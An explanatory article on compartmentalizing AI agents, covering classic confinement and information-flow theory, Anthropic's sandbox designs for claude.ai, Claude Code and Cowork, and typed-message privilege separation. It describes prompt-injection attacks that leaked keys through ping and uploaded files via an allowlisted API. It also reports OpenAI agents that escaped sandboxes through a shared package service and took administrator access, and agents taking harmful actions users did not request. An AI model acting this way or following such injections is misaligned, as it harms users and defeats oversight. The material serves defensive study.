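# Isolating AI agents and passing messages between their compartments in office software, coding and web browsing

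## Why agents are divided into compartments

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The user states the task in ordinary language, and the model responds by requesting a tool, such as a mailbox search. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from. The model then reads the updated context and picks the next call, repeating this until it gives a final answer. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary as a text file. To do this, the agent runs searches, retrieves individual messages and writes to local storage.

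Suppose a stranger has sent this user an email that mentions the event and ends by asking the reader to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The agent finds the email in its search and opens it. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of tokens (the word fragments it processes), so nothing forces it to treat the stranger's request differently from the user's. If the agent can also read the bank folder and send mail, it may forward the statement. This is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads and that the model treats as an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the text arrives through a document, a web page or a tool's output rather than from the user's keyboard. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's computer.

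Developers can train models to ignore such text, which reduces the number of successful attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a follow-up from the same research group, argues that this will not be enough, because persistent attackers have so far found ways round every defence that relies on the model's own judgement. This claim is a conjecture based on experience and has not been proved. The practical advice is to treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program, and to enforce limits from outside the model.

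One way of doing so is to split the agent system into compartments. A compartment is a part of a system with its own data and permissions, which other parts can reach only through a defined interface. In the email example, the compartment that reads strangers' messages might have no access to the bank folder and no way to send anything. The technique comes from ordinary software. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems and found that designers separate parts for different reasons. A sandbox protects the rest of the system from one untrusted part, such as the code that parses requests to a web server. A safebox protects one trusted part, typically a store of cryptographic keys, from everything around it. Where two parts are mutually untrusted, the boundary has to protect each from the other.

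What designers put inside a compartment varies too. A designer worried about a particular piece of code isolates that code, while a server whose clients distrust one another needs a separate compartment for each client's data. Designers of agents face the same choice. An office assistant handles mail and calendars that belong to several people, a coding agent runs programs, and a browser agent moves between websites where its user is logged in. Do these domains need different boundaries, or can one design work for all of them? Compartments that share a task must also exchange information, so what can one send to another without spreading an attack?

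### Confinement, privilege and the confused deputy

The second question is more than fifty years old. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a program, the customer, that calls another program, the service, and gives it private data. Access controls could already stop the service from accessing anything else, but not from leaking the data it had been given. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak leaves the victim with no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

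Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a service can leak private data to its owner. It uses a storage channel when it writes to a file in the owner's directory or sends the owner a message. It uses a legitimate channel when it encodes data in the amounts on a bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It uses a covert channel when it varies how much it computes between disk accesses to signal to another program that watches the system's performance. An agent compartment that holds private data poses the same risk even if nobody designed it to steal, because injected text can make it leak the data partway through an honest task.

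Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictured protection as a wall around each object, a door in the wall and a guard at the door. They set out eight design principles, of which these recur constantly in work on agents:

- Least privilege: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage from an error, and it tells the designer where to put the walls.
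- Complete mediation: the guard must check every access to every object, including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- Least common mechanism: users should share as little machinery as possible, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in this set the host operating system, the isolation mechanism, the written policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action under that policy. Designers try to keep the set small because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, a flaw that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use. Someone has to find it by inspection, and only simple designs can be inspected thoroughly.

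An operating system can check every request correctly and still allow a harmful action. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

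Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its operators and its user. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have had no token for it. An agent with its user's credentials is in the same position as the compiler whenever it acts on a stranger's text. The mail server sends the bank statement because the request comes from an authorized account.

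### Labels for secrecy and trust

Permissions control who may open a file, but not what happens to its contents afterwards. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example in which Tom allows Dick, but not Harry, to read a private file. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly makes a copy that Harry may read, even though every step complies with the permissions. The remedy is to label the data itself, so that the restriction also applies to copies. A label records who may read the data (confidentiality) and how far the system trusts its source (integrity).

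Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put such labels into mathematical form. A policy has a finite set of security classes, a relation → and an operation ⊕. The statement A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. The class A ⊕ B, called the join, is the label of anything computed from A and B together. Denning required that → be a partial order: every class may flow into itself, permission carries through intermediate steps, and two classes that may flow into each other are one class. There must also be a lowest class that may flow anywhere. The join must satisfy two conditions:

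- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B
- if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

The first condition makes a result at least as restricted as each of its inputs, and the second makes it no more restricted than they require. Together these assumptions make the classes a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class above them both and a highest class below them both. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a set of these categories. A flow is legal when the destination's set contains the source's, and the join of two classes is the union of their sets. A letter that draws on a medical and a financial record is therefore labeled {medical, financial} and may go only to a place cleared for both.

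Information can also move without being copied. Denning's paper has a one-line program that sets b to 0 if a equals 0. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even when the assignment never ran. An agent leaks information in the same way if it sends a harmless reminder only when a private file contains a certain word, even though the reminder quotes nothing from the file.

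Two sets of rules apply such lattices to running programs. Bell and LaPadula (1973) began formal work on secrecy in *Secure Computer Systems*, and Kenneth Biba later proposed corresponding rules for integrity. In Sandhu's notation, s is a subject (a running program), o is an object (a file or message), λ is the confidentiality label and ω is the integrity label. The sign ≥ means "at least as secret as" for λ and "at least as trusted as" for ω.

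| Rules | s may read o only if | s may write o only if | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | λ(s) ≥ λ(o) | λ(s) ≤ λ(o) | Read nothing more secret than your own level; write nothing to a less secret place |
| Biba | ω(s) ≤ ω(o) | ω(s) ≥ ω(o) | Read nothing less trusted than your own level; write nothing to a more trusted place |

Sandhu notes that the secrecy rules alone let even an unclassified program overwrite a secret file, since information then flows upwards. The integrity rules prevent this. Sandhu also explains why the secrecy rule on writing applies to programs and not people. The model assumes that a person with a clearance will not put secrets into a public memo, but a program may contain hidden code from someone else. An agent should be treated as a program, however trustworthy its user, because any page it reads may supply the hidden code.

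A system that needs both kinds of protection gives each object both labels. When two pieces of data meet, the result takes the higher secrecy and the lower trust:

(λ₁, ω₁) ⊕ (λ₂, ω₂) = (λ₁ ⊔ λ₂, ω₁ ⊓ ω₂)

Here ⊔ gives the lowest label at or above both labels, and ⊓ gives the highest label at or below both. Combining a private salary sheet from a trusted source with a public web page from an unknown source produces data labeled private and untrusted. If the only levels are public and private, and trusted and untrusted, this label is the top of the combined lattice, so data with any label may flow into it but none may flow out to any other label.

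An agent's outputs quickly reach the highest classification. A few early systems computed labels as programs ran; Saltzer and Schroeder mention one, ADEPT, that marked each output file with the highest classification among its inputs. For ordinary code, an analyst can often assign more precise labels by tracing which input affected which output. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, so, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the system has to assume that each output carries the labels of everything in the context. The result is label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless for telling data apart. Avoiding this is a strong reason for compartments, largely separate from preventing break-ins or escapes. A model that has read only a stranger's email produces text with that email's label, and a salary sheet in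 another compartment keeps its own.

A system that never relaxed its rules on data flow would be of little use. For example, an assistant that had looked at a private calendar could not offer a client a free hour. Systems therefore need deliberate exceptions. Declassification lets specified secret data out, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose, as when an agent enters a delivery date from a supplier's email in the user's calendar. Sandhu describes an exception for secrecy in which high-level data may flow to a sanitizing process, and that process may write to a low-level place, but data may not flow directly from high to low. This violates the requirement that permission carry through intermediate steps, so the exception falls outside the lattice, and the lattice's mathematics cannot guarantee that the sanitizer works correctly. The sanitizer's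 code therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base. A valid signature on a document doesn't settle whether to endorse it, because the signature establishes who wrote the text, not whether the text is safe.

### Four difficulties with agents

Christodorescu and colleagues, who work at Google, Meta and several universities and security firms, found four difficulties in applying these ideas to agents.

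One reason for dividing agents into compartments concerns the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that its security depends on. A processor's no-execute bit, which marks memory whose contents the machine will never run as instructions, works every time, whereas a language model that decides which actions to allow works only with some probability. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99 percent of the time and point out that an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and real attackers do better than chance because they search for inputs that work. In 2025 the group doubted that anyone could build provable defences on such a base. In its 2026 paper, it took the more consistent position that the model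 should be moved out of the trusted base altogether. The guard must then withstand any request the model might make, as the core of an operating system must withstand any call from a hostile program.

The guard then needs a policy, and for agents the right policy changes with each task. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions at installation, but an agent has only the user's latest instruction to go on. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", on a site where programmers discuss their projects. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site or in the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read and no longer needs to write. But its context already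 holds the text of the issue, which outsiders may have written, so an attacker may be able to dictate the new policy if a component derives it from that context. Wiping the context first is safe but erases the agent's memory of the work. If a second model writes the policy instead, security again depends on a probabilistic system, because there is no precise specification to check the model's output against.

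It is also unclear which layer should enforce a policy. In conventional systems, each layer controls its own kind of object, such as files for an operating system or cookies for a browser. Agents turn a sentence directly into tool calls, some as basic as a mouse click. A rule about clicks can't separate purchases from other actions, and a rule against "sharing sensitive data" doesn't correspond to any particular click or keystroke. The 2026 paper describes an example of this problem in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The product asked for human approval before many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let the network test command ping run freely. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and pass them to ping as part of an internet address. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker through network traffic, which the approval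 check didn't cover because it operated on command names.

The last difficulty is that following new instructions is often the agent's job. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change what an agent does. An agent asked to summarize issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another one and reasonably decide to summarize both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by the source of the new instruction and how far it changes the task. They compare the problem to that of programs that load extra code while running, especially web pages. Browsers manage the risk with several sandboxes and with rules such as the same-origin policy, which keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data. But a browser can identify the address each script came from, and the page's owner has decided which scripts belong on it. It is hard to establish where a sentence in an agent's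 context came from, and users often leave the task vague on purpose, expecting the agent to fill in the details from what it reads.

Compartments address some of these difficulties better than others. Isolating the model handles the first fairly well, because the restrictions hold whatever the model decides. The other three remain wherever the isolation lets something through, because someone must still decide what may pass, at what level to check it, and whether the recipient may act on it.

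### What has to cross the wall

A confined program cannot leak if it calls no other program, but Lampson considered this rule of total isolation "quite impractical", since even reading a file involves the operating system. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, in 2026 OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes during internal training and evaluation, with some of the model's own safeguards switched off. The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents used this service to communicate between runs and reach the internet, compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The package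 service sent requests for the agents that the network rules would have blocked if the agents had sent them directly, which makes it a deputy much like Hardy's compiler. It was also the kind of shared mechanism Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about. The paper treats the incident as evidence that the isolation was incomplete, not that isolation is futile. That reading is fair, though such systems are hard to run without large shared services.

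A compartment that reads email must report what it finds to be useful, so a channel for messages remains even if every accidental opening is sealed. In conventional software, Lefeuvre and colleagues call the checking of everything that crosses a boundary interface safety, and they treat it as a key problem of the field. Confused deputies arise when these checks are poor. Ordinary code does a fixed set of things with a message, but a language model can be redirected by a free-text message just as it could by the original email. If the email reader's summary repeats the line about the bank statement, the injection reaches the second model inside a legitimate message. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks in which one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others in this way, so that routine coordination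 spreads the compromise.

Lampson observed that if the system restricts the form of the bill, a dishonest service can leak only a few bits or tens of bits through it. Designers can restrict messages between agent compartments in the same way, allowing only typed values such as a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a preset list. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, too little to convey a sentence about bank statements. The limit helps with both labels, since it caps the secrets that can leave a compartment and keeps instructions from entering the next.

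An attacker can still make a compartment give a false answer when its message is limited to one bit. A control-flow attack changes which actions an agent takes, and a one-bit message gives an attacker little scope to invent new ones. A data-flow attack leaves the actions as planned and corrupts or leaks the values they use. Suppose the privileged model, which chooses the actions and never sees untrusted text, asks the email reader whether a supplier has confirmed an order, and plans to pay the invoice if the answer is yes. Whoever wrote the email can still trigger the payment by getting the reader to answer yes.

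## Three Anthropic products with three different boundaries

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has three agent products, each with a different boundary. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a coding agent, works directly on a developer's computer. Claude Cowork, an office assistant, originally ran on the user's desktop in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes these designs and several ways they failed.

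Anthropic is describing its own products and chose which incidents to include. Most of the figures come from usage data that outsiders cannot inspect. Outsiders can check some of the account, since the company released the code of Claude Code's sandbox and, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, one of the leaks was already public. Willison (2026) praised the account because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly. Anthropic edited the web page on October 18, 2026, but kept its May date, section headings and opening text. The products have changed more visibly since May. A second model now handles most approvals in Claude Code by default, and Cowork has begun moving to the cloud.

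A company can limit the damage an agent can do by supervising its actions, with a person or another model approving them, or by restricting what it is able to do. Restriction works the same way against a careless user, a misbehaving model and an outside attacker, because a password that never enters a sandbox cannot leak from it. Training the model only makes harm less likely. In one prompt-injection test that Anthropic cites, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

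| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork (local version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox around commands | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What crosses it | Conversation, generated files, results from connected services | File reads, writes to the project folder, traffic to approved addresses | Files in folders the user selects, traffic to approved addresses |
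| Who approves exceptions | Nobody, case by case | The user; since August 2026 a classifier by default on most plans | Nobody, case by case, in the original design |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | The user must understand shell commands | Slow start, disk space, battery |

### A container on the company's servers

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files and the network. Containers normally share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the container. Anthropic therefore runs code in claude.ai under gVisor, an open-source layer that handles requests the container would otherwise send to the host's kernel. None of this code runs on the user's computer, and the container's files last only for one session.

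This makes the security problem fairly traditional. Anthropic has to protect its own systems from the code and its customers from one another. Before launch, it worked mainly on network configuration and on how its internal services identify themselves. It focused its reviews on the parts it had written itself, because gVisor and the Linux filters that limit a program's requests to the kernel had already withstood years of attack.

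The files' short life also protects against attacks, because text that an attacker plants in one of them does not carry over to the next session. Claude Code and Cowork, however, keep project folders and instruction files between sessions, and Anthropic expects attackers to plant text there that the agent will reload every time it starts.

A container does not control what the model reads. claude.ai can call connectors, which link it to outside services such as the code-hosting site GitHub. Even a connector that Anthropic has checked for malware and approved can deliver a document with hidden instructions. A tool on a remote server can also change its behaviour after the user has approved it, whereas users can keep a local tool at one version and read its code.

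### A sandbox on the developer's computer

Claude Code is of little use without access to a developer's files, command line and network. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing to a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought developers could judge these requests because they can read shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and already install software from untrusted sources several times a week.

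Within weeks, users showed signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. They approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve those too. To judge how attentive users are, we need to know whether they refuse the dangerous requests.

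To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people tire. But even the fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, since they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check.

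The company had earlier reduced the number of questions to the user by adding a sandbox based on Seatbelt, a macOS security feature, and bubblewrap, a similar tool for Linux. Commands inside the sandbox can read files and write within the project folder without asking the user, but they have no network access by default. The same restrictions apply to any programs that a command starts. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a sandbox needs both file and network limits. An agent with unrestricted network access could send away secret keys, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. All network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which asks the user about each new address.

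In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The added safety comes from the sandbox's limits, and users may also read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure attacks prevented or how carefully users read. Users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

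Commands can also bypass the sandbox. A process outside it, with greater permissions, controls whether the restrictions apply to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a click by a tired user can cause this process to run a command without the restrictions.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began using a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, to make most of these decisions in new sessions on several of its plans. In this setup, called auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the project without approval. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more harm. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

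According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to argue for an exception, and removes tool results so that text from a poisoned web page cannot reach the classifier directly. In effect, the classifier that approves the agent's actions has its own compartment and receives a restricted message. This is a looser restriction than allowing only typed values, because an agent under an attacker's influence still writes the text of its tool calls.

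The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a test with 128 ambiguous scenarios. The classifier probably works well on plainly dangerous commands but poorly when the user's wishes are unclear.

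### A virtual machine, and what later moved out of it

Cowork's users are mostly office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge a shell command that finds and deletes files, so it chose a boundary that does not depend on their approval.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. On the user's computer, it could reach only Claude's settings folder and the workspace folder the user had selected. Login credentials stayed in the password store on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine. The user could make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms, two of which work from outside the virtual machine's operating system and would still hold if the agent took full control inside. No outside process could grant an exception, so an attacker could not use an injected prompt to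 get one.

In this design, if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed with it, and the user was left with a frozen program that could not help find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the program that passes requests between the model and its tools, onto the host. The code that Claude writes and runs stayed in the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved out the local MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol standard. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, they broke when it updated, and some needed to work with databases on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

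Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code. The code is still limited in this way, but according to an Anthropic help page, the loop also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages, and these actions now take place directly on the user's computer. A permission system in the application controls them, and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, no longer separates them from the rest of the computer. The move improved reliability, but it added the permission system, which is Anthropic's own code, to the trusted computing base. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) covers a dispute between outside researchers and Anthropic over the virtual machine's isolation on Windows. Anthropic replied that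 the finding was not a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the computer.

The boundary has since moved again, this time to the cloud. Anthropic brought Cowork to phones and the web in July 2026, and by October the new version ran its virtual machine in the cloud, with a separate sandbox for each session. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, said that users had disliked how the local virtual machine affected disk space, battery life and performance, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. On Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own device before October 6, 2026 still run locally.

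Cowork now resembles claude.ai with a connection to the user's computer. The virtual machine accesses local files by sending requests to the desktop app, which carries them out. Anthropic says local tools, the browser and screen control also depend on the app, and a cloud session loses all of them when the user closes the app. The agent's code therefore no longer runs on the same computer as the user's files, and every request for a file has to go through the app. How well this design protects the files depends on which requests the app accepts. Moving the virtual machine to the cloud affects privacy less than it may seem to, because the model always ran there and any text it read already left the computer.

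### How the boundaries failed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that all came from the order of events at start-up. When a developer opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it, but it used to read the project's settings first. Those settings can include commands that run automatically, so a developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could run the stranger's commands before answering. A folder's contents may come from anyone, so being on the developer's own computer doesn't make it safe. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads or runs anything of this kind. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked, explicitly covered start-up.

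In another case the attack came through the user. During an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed a prompt to an Anthropic employee and asked them to run it, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This rate shows how reliably one prompt worked once someone had pasted it in. It does not measure how often employees fall for such emails.

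The model is trained to watch for departures from what the user wants, which did not help here because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation, such as keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the outgoing transfer. Auto mode now has a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. This addresses the case, but a model still has to recognize that an action belongs in the category.

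After the exercise, staff discussed the prompt on Slack, the company's chat service, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack too. Those agents could now find the attack text, so the staff added a distinctive string to the discussion that would show them if an agent had read it.

The most instructive failure involved Cowork's egress control, which limits where data may be sent. Programs in the virtual machine could contact only addresses on an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own API because Cowork cannot work without it. Outsiders showed that a malicious file in the user's folder, containing hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account, could get Claude to upload the user's other files to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, including the proxy, which let the files through because their destination was on the list.

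Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but an entry on it gives the agent much more than a destination. Suppose that an address d offers a set of functions F(d) and serves a set of accounts A(d). If the proxy checks only the address, an entry for d permits every combination in

F(d) × A(d)

as long as the sender has a valid key for the account. For Anthropic's interface, the functions included uploading files and the accounts included the attacker's. The entry was therefore a capability, and a far broader one than anybody had intended. Hardy's compiler had a similar fault: the system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not on whose authority it was doing so.

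Anthropic fixed this by binding each request to the session. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts traffic to Anthropic's interface and passes only requests with the token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a key that arrived in a file. This reduces A(d) to the user's own account, and an upload can no longer deliver files to a stranger. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer, but a program with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with it there.

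The token protects only the route through Anthropic's interface. According to the security company Pluto Security, the default list on Cowork's business plans also included public software registries and a code-hosting site, each with its own functions and accounts. An administrator who adds an address should ask what an agent could do there with somebody else's account. The web version of Claude Code has a narrower check for git, which programmers use to track changes. The sandbox holds only a limited credential, and a proxy outside it confirms details such as the project branch before attaching the real credential. This is safer than checking an address, but each service needs its own check.

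Anthropic concluded from these incidents that the standard components held while the code it had built around them failed. At OpenAI, however, the package service that failed was an off-the-shelf product, as *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts. Like Anthropic's proxy, that service had to let some traffic through a boundary that blocked the rest.

### How far to rely on the user's judgement

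Anthropic recommends matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. A developer can have a light sandbox and decide on exceptions, while an office worker gets a sealed machine. The advice is sound for office workers, because a permission prompt does not protect someone who cannot understand it. It is weaker for developers, who can understand the prompts but often do not read them.

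Many developers have turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. This can work for coding mistakes, which the user can undo, but it does little against a leak because the data has already gone by the time the user notices.

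Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The AI took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users could choose their own mode, so differences between the users and their work may explain part of the gap. Still, these figures provide no evidence that an expert's approval is a strong enough barrier to justify a weaker sandbox.

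The choice of product is also a poor guide to a user's skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. The health technology company Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Some of these people presumably know no more about shell commands than a typical Cowork user. The product does not determine the boundary either, since Claude Code can also run in a container or a separate virtual machine, according to Anthropic's documentation.

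People may judge some questions better than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern a plan's quality and not its safety, but they show that users read plans. Users can answer which folder an agent may work in and whether its plan is right, so it would make sense to ask them those questions and to set the strength of the isolation by how much the agent could damage or leak.

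Stronger isolation makes it harder for a company's security team to monitor the agent. Many businesses use endpoint detection and response software, which monitors each computer for signs of intrusion. When their security teams evaluated the local version of Cowork, they found that the virtual machine confining Claude also prevented this software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Logs are also weak evidence of a prompt injection, because a leak through a permitted channel appears in them as a successful, authorized request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this slows the agent down and misses some attacks. The move to the cloud does not solve the monitoring problem either, because software on the laptop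 can detect the desktop app opening a file but not what the agent then does with it.

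## One message rule tested on shopping, calendars and bug fixing

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, but the same model inside it usually reads untrusted text and chooses the next action. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing these jobs between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take control of it at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes results between the models.

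Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and have the quarantined model summarize it. The controller pastes the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. Because the privileged model receives the variables' names but not their contents, an instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but cannot reach the model that has the tools.

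Developers call such variables opaque. The controller has to keep them opaque, so it is part of the trusted computing base. One programming mistake that copied a variable's contents into the privileged model's context would undo the separation. Willison worried about such mistakes and called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

Some later systems are still called "dual-LLM" but drop the restriction. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarizes each tool's output and the privileged model reads the summary. The quarantined model is prompted to copy only plain facts such as filenames and status codes, but an attacker who controls that model also controls the summary.

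The strict pattern suits tasks in which the privileged model can choose every action without seeing the untrusted text. It fails when the next action depends on that text. A coding agent cannot fix a reported bug if the report is in a variable it cannot open, and an assistant cannot arrange a meeting without learning which times the other person offered. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested this on 232 real software bugs. An undefended agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of them. When the researchers split the agent and let no message pass from the part that read the bug reports to the part that edited the code, it fixed none.

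Willison had let the controller pass on the quarantined model's answer in one case, when the model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories and the controller can check that the answer is one of them. Two years later, a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this exception into a general rule and tested it.

### Four types of value

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, let the quarantined model send the privileged model only these types of value:

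- integers
- decimals
- booleans (true or false)
- a choice from a list that the developer has fixed in advance

A message may combine several of these values, and two of the group's three designs send lists of them. Any free text must still go in an opaque variable.

The argument for the rule is that an injected command needs words of the attacker's choosing. Integers, decimals and booleans can't carry such words. A choice from a preset list may contain words, but the developer wrote them and the attacker can only pick among them. So even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model, it can't send the privileged model an instruction to forward a bank statement. Unlike training or attack detection, this protection doesn't depend on how well either model resists injection, so developers can use it with any model.

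In exchange, the developer has to decide in advance what the privileged model will need to know. That is feasible for an application with one purpose, but much harder for a general assistant, because users could ask it for anything.

### Three agents, with and without the rule

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary agent and a divided one for each of three tasks. They measured utility (the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes) and attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal).

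| Task | Model | Utility, ordinary agent | Utility, divided agent | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, divided agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

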